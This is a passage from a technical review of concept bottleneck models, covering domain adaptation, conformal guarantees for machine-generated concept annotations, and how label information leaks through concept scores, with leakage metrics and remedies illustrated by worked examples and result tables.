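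The cap probably had little effect in many of the experiments. A discriminator that cannot tell the domains apart has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$, so a cap at or above this value allows full alignment. Xu and colleagues set the cap $\tau$ to 0.7 in five of their nine tasks.

The table compares CUDA with an ordinary CBM on target images. In the source images for the Waterbirds tasks, land birds appear on land and water birds on water, and the target images reverse this. MNIST-M places MNIST's handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

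| Source and target | Concept accuracy, CBM | Concept accuracy, CUDA | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 93.6% | 94.6% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 classes | 93.5% | 95.2% | 63.9% | 75.9% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 86.3% | 98.5% | 49.7% | 95.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 89.6% | 95.2% | 65.0% | 82.5% |

On digits, concept and label accuracy both improved greatly. The digit concepts are strokes and shapes such as "ring" and "wedge", chosen to suit the ten digits, so recognising the digit may be enough to predict them. On birds, label accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points, but concept accuracy rose by less than 2. The concept vectors can carry information beyond the concept values, and this may explain much of the improvement in label accuracy.

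Xu and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the label error $R^Y_T$ in the target domain, for two classes:

$$R^Y_T\le R^Y_{S,\text{o}}+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\eta+K\,\mathbb E_S\lVert\hat c-c\rVert.$$

The first term is the source label error when the head receives true concepts. The second is the divergence between the source's concept vectors, built from true concepts, and the target's, built from predicted ones. The third, $\eta$, is the smallest total label error that a single head could have on both sets of vectors. The last is the concept error on source images, multiplied by a constant.

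No term in the bound measures concept error on the target domain. Suppose half of the birds in each domain have black wings, and the extractor predicts this concept correctly in the source but reverses it in the target. The two domains can then have identical distributions of concept vectors and the source concept error can be zero, although "black wings" is wrong on every target image. If the label doesn't depend on wing colour, $\eta$ can also be small, and the bound correctly implies that the predicted labels are accurate. If the label does depend on it, $\eta$ is large, but detecting this requires target labels. Concept accuracy therefore still has to be checked on labelled target images, even when the distributions are aligned.

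### Guarantees for annotations by language models

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) attaches a statistical guarantee to machine annotations. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class. Grounding DINO then searches each image for the concepts listed for its class and gives each detection a confidence score. The method keeps detections that score above a cutoff, which is chosen using calibration images held out of training.

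The choice uses conformal risk control, which works for any distribution of images. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the cutoff is lowered. To keep its expected value on a new image at or below $\alpha$, one takes the highest cutoff at which the average loss on $N$ calibration images is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{N}.$$

For $\alpha=0.2$ and $N=1{,}000$, this is 0.1992. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, as in a random split of one dataset. It doesn't extend to images from a different source.

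Li and Huai control three losses. The first is low when the kept concepts resemble the image more than other classes' concepts do, the second when they represent the class's full concept list, and the third when they differ from one another. All three are computed from similarities between CLIP-style embeddings of images and phrases, and none measures whether an annotation matches a human label.

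The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the annotations are true. Adding a concept to an image's set, even a false one, never increases any of the three losses. Li and Huai show the method dropping a wrong label, "yellow eyes", and attribute this to the first loss. But the losses only determine the common cutoff. The method dropped the label because the detector's confidence in it was below that cutoff, and would have kept it if the confidence had been above.

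Some targets are also unreachable. The first loss is 1 minus a ratio, which is the kept concepts' total similarity to the image divided by the total for all other classes' concepts. If the 200 bird species have concept lists of similar length and similarities of similar size, the ratio is at most about 1/199, so the loss cannot fall much below 0.995. Li and Huai report values of at most 0.7 on all three of their datasets, including CUB, which would require a different normalisation from the one in their formula. When no cutoff meets the target, the method keeps every detection, and the guarantee no longer holds.

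Another problem is that the annotations depend partly on the class, as CUB's species-level labels do, because the search covers only concepts on the class's list. For example, a Blue Jay with a yellow crown could not receive the label "yellow crown" unless that concept was on the Blue Jay list.

The same statistical method would be more useful with a loss based on human labels. A builder could have people annotate 500 task images and define the loss as the share of absent concepts that the detector reports as present. This loss falls as the cutoff rises, so the builder would choose the lowest cutoff at which the average loss is at most $0.05-0.95/500=0.0481$. The expected share on a new image would then be at most 5%. This limits only the average over images and concepts, so if the remaining false reports all occurred on pictures of water, the extractor could still learn water in place of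 boats.

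## Measuring extra information in the concept scores

An extractor that gets every concept right after rounding can still pass information to the label head that the concepts do not contain. Concept accuracy cannot detect this leakage, but scores based on mutual information can. In standard CBMs, these scores predict reasonably well which models lose accuracy when someone corrects their concepts. They only compare a model with its concept labels, so they miss anything extra that the labels already contain. They can also be close to zero in a model that bypasses the measured values when predicting the label.

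### A perfectly accurate score that contains the label

Suppose a concept $c$ and a label $y$ are independent coin tosses, so that knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the label. An extractor gives each image one of four scores:

| | $y=0$ | $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $c=1$ | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Rounding the score gives $c$ every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. The position within each half gives $y$, because the lower value always means $y=0$. A head given only the true concept gets half the labels right, while one given the score can get all of them right.

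Other common measures of concept quality are not much better at detecting the problem. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is perfect, because every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it. The cross-entropy of 0.44 bits might raise suspicion, but the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 encode the label equally well with a cross-entropy of only 0.02 bits. Giving the concept loss more weight can therefore push the scores towards 0 and 1 without removing the label information.

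The head's form determines how much of this information it can use. A linear head has a single cut-off on this score, so it can get at most 75% of the labels right, while a small neural network can get all of them right.

### The one-concept test

Margeloiu and colleagues found the first sign that real CBMs behave like this. They trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck, and repeated this for each concept. For comparison, a concept oracle predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The table shows the root mean square error on the grade.

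| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models predicted the grade far better than the true concept allows. For the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. An ordinary network with no concept layer had about the same error as the joint model, so a single score named after one X-ray finding contained nearly all the information the network could extract about the grade. With all ten concepts, the oracle beat every model, so the comparison no longer reveals leakage.

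Margeloiu and colleagues argue that independent and sequential training do not reward the extractor for learning the label, and these models stayed much closer to the oracle. But the sequential model still had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. This suggests that the concept scores contain some extra information even when the label never influences the extractor.

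### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer for both was always "no", so the true concepts could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. They then froze the extractor and trained a head to predict odd or even from its two scores. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

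The extra information arises because a concept probability depends on how far the image lies from the classifier's decision boundary, so an image that looks more like a 4 gets a higher score even when it is not a 4. In this case, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

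The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In a second task, labels could be predicted from the true concepts with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential CBM reached 95.9% when the extractor's outputs were unbounded and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to between 0 and 1.

In joint training, concept scores carry more extra information when concepts are missing from the bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are present. With only two concepts in the bottleneck, the best possible AUC for the label is 0.875, but a jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with no information about that concept would give 0.5. Adding an unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept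 did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn it.

### What hard concepts fix

Rounding the scores removes the hidden label in the coin-toss example, because only $c$ remains. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirms this on two datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. A CBM with soft concepts predicted the label with high accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 50% with hard concepts.

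Hard concepts can still leak a little information about the label through their mistakes. Suppose the extractor in the coin-toss example outputs hard concepts and wrongly marks the concept as present on a fifth of the images with $c=0$ and $y=1$, but makes no other mistakes. It is 95% accurate, and its outputs contain 0.007 bits about the label, compared with 1 bit in the soft score.

A larger problem is that many hard concepts can together describe an image in detail, even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and defined each "concept" by which side of a plane an image was on. They used these concepts to predict whether the digit was odd or even.

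| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is the extra accuracy from using soft scores, and it grows with the number of concepts. The true values of the random concepts are related to the label, so the accuracy in the hard column is not leakage in the strict sense. But because random concepts can reach this accuracy, a hard CBM's task accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are relevant.

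### Two leakage scores

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues define a score for each kind of extra information. Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept tell us about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\big[\,I(y;\hat c_i)-I(y;c_i)\,\big]_+}{H(y)},$$

where $[a]_+$ equals $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

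In the coin-toss example, the true concept contains no information about the label, the score contains 1 bit, and the label has an entropy of 1 bit. CTL is therefore $(1-0)/1=1$, its highest possible value.

CTL is closely related to the conditional information $I(y;\hat c_i\mid c_i)$, the other common measure of leakage. Expanding $I(\hat c_i,c_i;y)$ with the chain rule in both orders gives

$$I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)=I(y;\hat c_i\mid c_i)-I(y;c_i\mid\hat c_i).$$

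The first term on the right is the leaked information, and the second is the information in the true concept that the score lost. If rounding the score always gives the true concept, nothing is lost, and CTL equals the leakage divided by $H(y)$. When the score is inaccurate, the two terms can cancel. Suppose two independent concepts, "striped" and "spotted", define four equally common classes, and the unit named "striped" outputs the value of "spotted". Its CTL is zero because it contains 1 bit about the class, just as the true concept does. CTL should therefore always be read together with concept accuracy.

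Interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. Write $J(a,b)=I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ for the mutual information of two variables relative to their entropies. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\big[\,J(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-J(c_i,c_j)\,\big]_+.$$

Suppose the four-valued score also encoded a second, independent concept instead of the label, and the second concept's own score were exactly 0 or 1. The two scores would share 1 bit of information and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so ICL would be $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Averaging CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one value of each for the whole model.

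CTL examines each concept separately, so it can detect leakage on CUB that would be hidden if all the concepts were considered together. A head trained on all 112 true attributes identifies every species, so the concept scores can't add any information about the species once all the true attributes are known. But the score for "blue crown" alone can still contain far more information about the species than the colour of the crown does.

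*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "leakage" differently, applying "task leakage" to cases where $I(Y;X\mid C)>0$. This condition means that the concept set is incomplete, and it can hold even when the scores contain no extra information.

### Estimating the scores

For hard concepts, one can compute mutual information by counting. Continuous scores require an estimator, and Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) method. For each test image, it finds the distance to the third-nearest image using both variables together, then counts how many images lie within that distance on each variable separately. Small counts indicate that the two variables are closely related.

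Sorting the scores into bins is simpler but overestimates the information in small samples. With ten bins, a score unrelated to species would appear to contain about 0.2 bits of information about species on the 5,794 CUB test photographs, because there are only about 29 photographs per species. Repeating the calculation with shuffled species labels shows how much of a result comes from this bias.

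Another problem with ICL is that its upper limit of 1 assumes discrete variables. The differential entropy of a continuous score can be negative. For example, it is −1 bit for a score distributed uniformly over an interval of length one half. CTL avoids this problem because it divides only by the entropy of the label, which is discrete.

### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

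If a head relies on leaked information, replacing the predicted concepts with true ones removes that information and should hurt its predictions. Parisini and colleagues measure this with an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a separate head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives true concepts. A score of 0.30 means the model's own head is 30 percentage points less accurate.

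They looked for pairs of models that were almost equally accurate but reacted differently. They used three datasets: TabularToy, which has numerical inputs and three concepts, and dSprites and 3dshapes, which contain computer-generated images of simple objects. They trained every model jointly, with weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
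|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda=0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda=0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

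Both 3dshapes models have perfect concept and task accuracy, but the second model's head scores 67 points below the reference when given the true concepts. The leakage scores identify the worse model in all three pairs.

The correlation between CTL and the intervention score was statistically significant on all eight datasets. It ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, to 0.84, and was 0.72 on CUB. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. The models differed mainly in $\lambda$ and in whether they used probabilities or logits, and both choices affect leakage and interventions. The correlations are therefore good evidence for comparing versions of one design, but weaker evidence about a new design.

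The intervention score can miss leakage. In the coin-toss example, the head's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when it receives true concepts. But a head trained on true concepts is also right only 50% of the time, so the intervention score is zero even though CTL is 1.

### Earlier impurity scores

The usual measure before these scores was the oracle impurity score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and others proposed in 2023. For every ordered pair of concepts, one trains a small neural network to predict the true value of one concept from the score of the other, and records the AUC. OIS is the average difference between these AUCs and those obtained by predicting from true concept values. For the 112 concepts in CUB, this means training 12,432 networks.

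OIS measures only information about other concepts, so it can miss label information hidden in the concept scores. It also involves training networks, so repeated measurements of the same model vary widely. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was well above zero for hard CBMs, where CTL and ICL were close to zero as expected. The correlation between OIS and the intervention score was lower than CTL's on all eight datasets and was −0.06 on HAM10K. OIS did about as well as ICL on the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets.

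The niche impurity score, a related metric, measures information about a concept in groups of other concepts' scores. It was high even for hard CBMs and tended to be lower for models that leaked more.

### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test what makes a joint CBM leak.

**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero. Training became unreliable when $\lambda$ was too high. On TabularToy, only three of five runs reached 90% task accuracy with $\lambda$ at 10 or more, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again.

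A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability or a logit has a continuous range, so it can carry information beyond the concept. The lowest leakage reached by models with logits was higher than the lowest reached by models with probabilities.

**Missing concepts.** Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model can reduce its training loss by encoding signs of spread in a concept score such as tumour grade. When Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts from five datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

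A head that is too simple can increase leakage. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear head cannot express, the extractor can do part of the calculation and pass the result through the concept scores. Using a linear head for such labels increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) replaced a linear head with one that learns a curve for each concept and class. Leakage, measured by CTL, fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and the concept error halved, while task accuracy hardly changed.

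A builder can check for the last two causes before training a CBM by fitting several heads to the true concepts. If a flexible head is accurate and a linear one is not, the linear head is too simple. If every head is inaccurate, the concepts are probably incomplete.

### When the label bypasses the measured scores

A leakage score measures leakage only in the values used to compute it. Suppose a model outputs concept probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, all correct, and also gives the head a second number that encodes the label. In the coin-toss example, the CTL of the probabilities would be zero even though the head predicted every label from the second number. Some published designs have this structure.

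In a concept embedding model (CEM), the head takes a vector for each concept as input, not the concept's probability. When Parisini and colleagues increased the concept supervision in CEMs, the CTL and ICL of the probabilities fell, as in an ordinary CBM, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. Task accuracy also rose with the amount of label information in the vectors, and did not follow concept accuracy. A CEM can therefore leak heavily even when the CTL of its probabilities is near zero, so one has to measure the vectors. This is harder because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions. One can compare the estimates for 16-dimensional vectors between models, but cannot calculate CTL by subtracting the estimate for a one-dimensional true concept.

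Interventions are not a reliable check for CEMs either. CEM training often includes random interventions, which select the vector that matches the concept's true value. The model can learn to put more label information in that vector than in the other one, so correcting a concept improves the prediction partly because the selected vector carries this extra information. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this on TabularToy and CUB, but not on their other three datasets.

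*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard CBM, a CEM, a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) and an energy-based CBM (ECBM) on synthetic images of robots. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two types based on its body parts. Until someone intervenes, the ECBM predicts the label from the same encoding of the image that it uses to detect concepts. Like the CEM and ProbCBM, it therefore passes information from the image to the label beyond the listed concepts. For these three designs, low leakage in the concept probabilities would be weak evidence of what the label depends on.

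In one experiment, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for these robots could tell whether their feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy, although no listed concept contained this information. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a head trained on familiar robots could not use reliably. Measures of mutual information do not distinguish between information that is present and information that such a head can use.

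### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also use a leakage test that needs no concept labels. They round each predicted concept score to 0 or 1, using 0.5 as the cutoff, and feed the result back to the model as if a person had supplied it. Rounding doesn't change any yes-or-no answer, so accuracy would stay the same if only those answers mattered.

The table shows task accuracy before and after correcting all uncertain concepts with reference labels. In the first pair of columns, the models learned the true rule's concepts from correct labels. In the second pair, CLIP labelled the training concepts, and the CBM is a label-free CBM.

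| Model | True labels, before | True labels, after | CLIP labels, before | CLIP labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 72.9% |

With CLIP's labels, corrections reduced the accuracy of three of the four models. Feeding the models their own rounded answers reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so wrong labels are not needed to explain the drop. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on information in the exact scores, and they saw the same drop on two real datasets. The CEM's accuracy stayed stable, but this is not evidence against leakage, because only about 5% of robots had a concept uncertain enough to correct.

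Accuracy can also drop in this test for harmless reasons. Rounding a score of 0.6 to 1 discards real uncertainty about the concept, and a head trained on scores between 0.2 and 0.8 may predict poorly when given 0 and 1. Refitting the head on rounded scores removes the second problem, so if accuracy recovers, the drop came from the mismatch between the rounded scores and those the head was trained on.

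### Training on shuffled concept labels

Another test measures how well a model predicts the label when its concept labels are meaningless. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images, so that one image gets the concepts of another, and retrains the model with the same settings. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that uses only the concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

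Park ran the test on four designs. The latent-class CBM assigns images to typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates the others. The stochastic CBM models dependence between concepts with a Gaussian distribution over their logits.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Latent-class CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
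| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

The label-free CBM had an accuracy of 64.8% with its concepts in the right order, so shuffling them made practically no difference. With meaningless targets, its units probably become close to random mixtures of CLIP's features, which can be enough to classify well, as the earlier tests of random concepts showed. (The label-free CBM normally discards concepts that it fits badly. Park had to switch this filter off, because it would have removed all the shuffled ones.)

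Passing the test is less informative than failing it. When concept labels are shuffled, the best prediction for each concept is its overall frequency, which is the same for every image. Yes-or-no values based on these predictions contain no information about the image, so a hard CBM will almost certainly pass. Passing shows that the design has no hidden channel for the class label, but not that concepts trained on real labels match their names. Park's concept labels for CIFAR-100 came from CLIP, so a hard CBM could reproduce CLIP's systematic mistakes and still score 1.0%.

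### Whether accurate concepts leak less

Moreau and colleagues measured concept error and leakage in models that take a news article's summary and photograph as input. They divided the concepts in jointly trained models into three groups by error, and the group with the largest errors had significantly higher CTL than the other two. Concepts with higher CTL also had higher ICL. They suggest that better concept detection may reduce leakage, but leakage could also worsen detection, since a score that training has changed to encode the label will match its concept less well.

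The relation is much weaker across training methods. The table gives the methods' results with the larger of two CLIP networks on N24News (news articles in four categories) and 15 of the bird species in CUB.

| Data | Method | Task accuracy | Concept error (RMSE) | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N24News | Independent | 97.9% | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| N24News | Label-free | 98.3% | 1.723 | 0.271 | 0.061 |
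| N24News | CT-CBM | 98.5% | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.085 |
| N24News | f-CBM | 98.2% | 0.057 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| CUB | Independent | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| CUB | Label-free | 76.7% | 1.528 | 0.086 | 0.026 |
| CUB | CT-CBM | 77.8% | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| CUB | f-CBM | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

CT-CBM keeps only concepts it can detect well, and uses a side channel during training to absorb other information about the label. On N24News, its concept error was one-fourteenth of the label-free model's, but its CTL was about the same. Part of the difference in error may come from the scale of the scores, because the label-free loss rewards scores that follow the right pattern, whatever their size. On CUB, f-CBM had a larger concept error than CT-CBM but leaked less.

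Moreau and colleagues' own method, f-CBM, has a low CTL partly because its training loss includes an estimate of CTL. Their interventions on N24News provide more independent evidence. As they corrected more concepts, f-CBM was the only one of the four methods whose accuracy kept rising. They normalise ICL differently from Parisini and colleagues, so ICL values from the two papers are not comparable.

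All these values are measured against concept labels that come from similarity scores, not from people. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, none of which should involve much athletics. Under CTL, this difference counts as leakage only if it is greater than the difference in the annotations. If the annotating model gave food articles higher scores for "athletic performance" than technology articles, a CBM that copied those scores exactly would have a CTL of zero.

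## Deciding whether to remove the extra information

A builder who finds leakage can usually remove most of it through training. If the concepts leave out much of what determines the label, though, removing it can lower task accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. That loss is worth accepting when people need to check the reasons for a prediction. If the concepts are mainly there so that an expert can correct an accurate model, the builder can keep the extra information, but should put it in a separate channel and measure how much the predictions depend on it.

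### What leakage can spoil

A CBM explains a prediction with concept scores and their weights. If the score for tumour grade also encodes stage, which is how far the cancer has spread, a doctor who reads "high grade" can't tell that the model relied on stage. Parisini and colleagues warn that such a model may be unsafe for clinical decisions, because grade and stage are defined separately and doctors need both.

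Leakage can also give interventions side effects. In the example where an absent concept scores 0.1 or 0.4 depending on the label, a user who sees 0.4 and confirms that the concept is absent sets the score to 0. This flips the predicted label, even though the model was already right about the concept.

Hidden cues may also fail when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added random black and white pixels to test images. In a standard CBM, correcting a concept sets its unit to a constant, so correcting every concept stops the noise from affecting the label. In a concept embedding model (CEM), the vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy image. Even with every concept corrected, the CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

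### Training the head on true concepts

Independent training fits the extractor and the head separately, so training doesn't push the extractor to leak extra information. However, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how the head still receives probabilities at test time. The difference between 0.90 and 0.98 can therefore affect the head's prediction. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes that difference, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that hard concepts irrelevant to the task can still pass on information.

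These remedies can lower task accuracy even when the concepts fully determine the label. On CUB, Galliamov and colleagues measured a task accuracy of 70.8% for a joint CBM with soft concepts, 63.9% for an independent one, and 64.4% for an independent one with hard concepts. Concept accuracy was 95.6% for all three. One likely reason for the gap is that a head trained only on true concepts never learns to compensate for the extractor's usual mistakes.

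### Penalising what the concept does not explain

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose the Minimal CBM, which keeps soft scores but penalises any variation that the true concept doesn't explain. The extractor adds normal noise with variance 1 to each score, giving $z_j=g_j(x)+\text{noise}$. Training then minimises

$$L_Y+\beta\sum_j L_C(z_j,c_j)+\gamma\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big).$$

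Here $q(z_j\mid c_j)$ is a normal distribution, also with variance 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The last term is new. For two normal distributions of equal variance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so the penalty pulls every score towards 3 or −3. Its average is also an upper limit on the unwanted information:

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big)=I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big)\ge I(Z_j;X\mid C_j).$$

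Suppose the score for "blue crown" is centred on 2.9 for half of the blue-crowned birds and on 3.1 for the other half. The penalty is $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats, so the noisy score contains at most 0.007 of the 1 bit needed to tell which half a bird belongs to. Interventions also become simpler, because the builder can set a score to 3 or −3 instead of guessing a suitable logit.

On ambiguous images, the penalty can reach zero only if the concept score carries no information about the concept. If a crown is so dark that annotators might mark it blue or not blue, zero leftover information would require its score to follow both the distribution for blue crowns and the one for other crowns. The two distributions would then be identical, so the score could not distinguish blue crowns from others. A heavy penalty should therefore lower concept accuracy somewhat, although on CUB it fell only from 96.3%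 to 95.8%.

The table compares an ordinary CBM with Minimal CBMs trained with light and heavy penalties. For attributes missing from the concept list, leftover information is the share of uncertainty that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. MPI3D has images of objects on a robot arm, and AwA2 has photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The concept lists for CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2 are deliberately incomplete.

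| Data | Leftover, CBM | Leftover, light | Leftover, heavy | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, light | Task accuracy, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

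The heavy penalty worked on the two simple datasets but severely reduced accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop isn't a defect, since it means the model relies less on information outside its concepts. The penalty removed almost none of the extra information on CIFAR-10, and they acknowledge that removing all of it is hard on varied images.

The Shapes3D row also shows that the measure can miss leftover information. The label is the object's shape, which the listed concepts barely predict, and models that pass on only hard concepts reach about 30% accuracy. The lightly penalised model reached 100%, so its concept scores must still contain the label. The measure put leftover information at only 2.5% because it covered wall and floor colour but not shape.

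User corrections helped Minimal CBMs with light or medium penalties the most, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. An ordinary CBM sometimes made more errors as users corrected more concepts.

### Penalising all information about the image

The method of Galliamov and colleagues, whose PAC-Bayes argument requires a sufficiently small penalty weight, limits the total information between the image and the predicted concepts. Because the prediction depends only on the image, the chain rule splits this total in two:

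$$I(X;\hat C)=I(C;\hat C)+I(X;\hat C\mid C).$$

The first term is information about the true concepts, which the model should keep. A Minimal CBM penalises only the second term, the leftover information, whereas this method penalises both and relies on the concept loss to protect the first. This method also measures the information in the concept layer as a whole, so it misses information that one concept score duplicates from another. For example, if the crown colour score also encodes wing colour, which the wing colour score already contains, the total doesn't rise.

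The penalty nevertheless raised the joint model's task accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a dataset of photographed objects with annotated attributes. The oracle impurity score on CUB fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but tests by Parisini and colleagues showed that this score is unreliable. Some plain CBMs also kept less information about the image than their penalised versions did, even though the penalty is meant to remove information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with the rest. The gains may be real, but it is not clear that removing information produced them.

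### The case for keeping it

If the concepts leave out something that affects the label, a model that uses only the concepts' true content cannot predict the label as well as one that uses the whole image. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this fact to defend leakage. Annotation is expensive, nobody can list every relevant concept in advance, and even models with machine-generated concept lists tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. In practice, developers would then have to choose between an inaccurate model and a leaky one.

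The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Write $R$ for all the residuals together and $-i$ for "all concepts except $i$". The conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency: } I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

$$\text{localization: } I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

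Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localization means that a concept's contribution to the label is contained in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(c,r(x)),y\big)\big],$$

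where $r(x)$ is the residual. With cross-entropy and a flexible enough head, the lowest value of this loss for a given extractor is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises sufficiency. The proof assumes localization, which Espinosa Zarlenga expects to hold because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the head can read a concept from the place where training inserts its true value, the extractor doesn't need to store it elsewhere.

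The main experiment uses 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. It compares an independent CBM with a hybrid CBM that has 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 named ones and is trained with the extra loss.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Five largest weights per species shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

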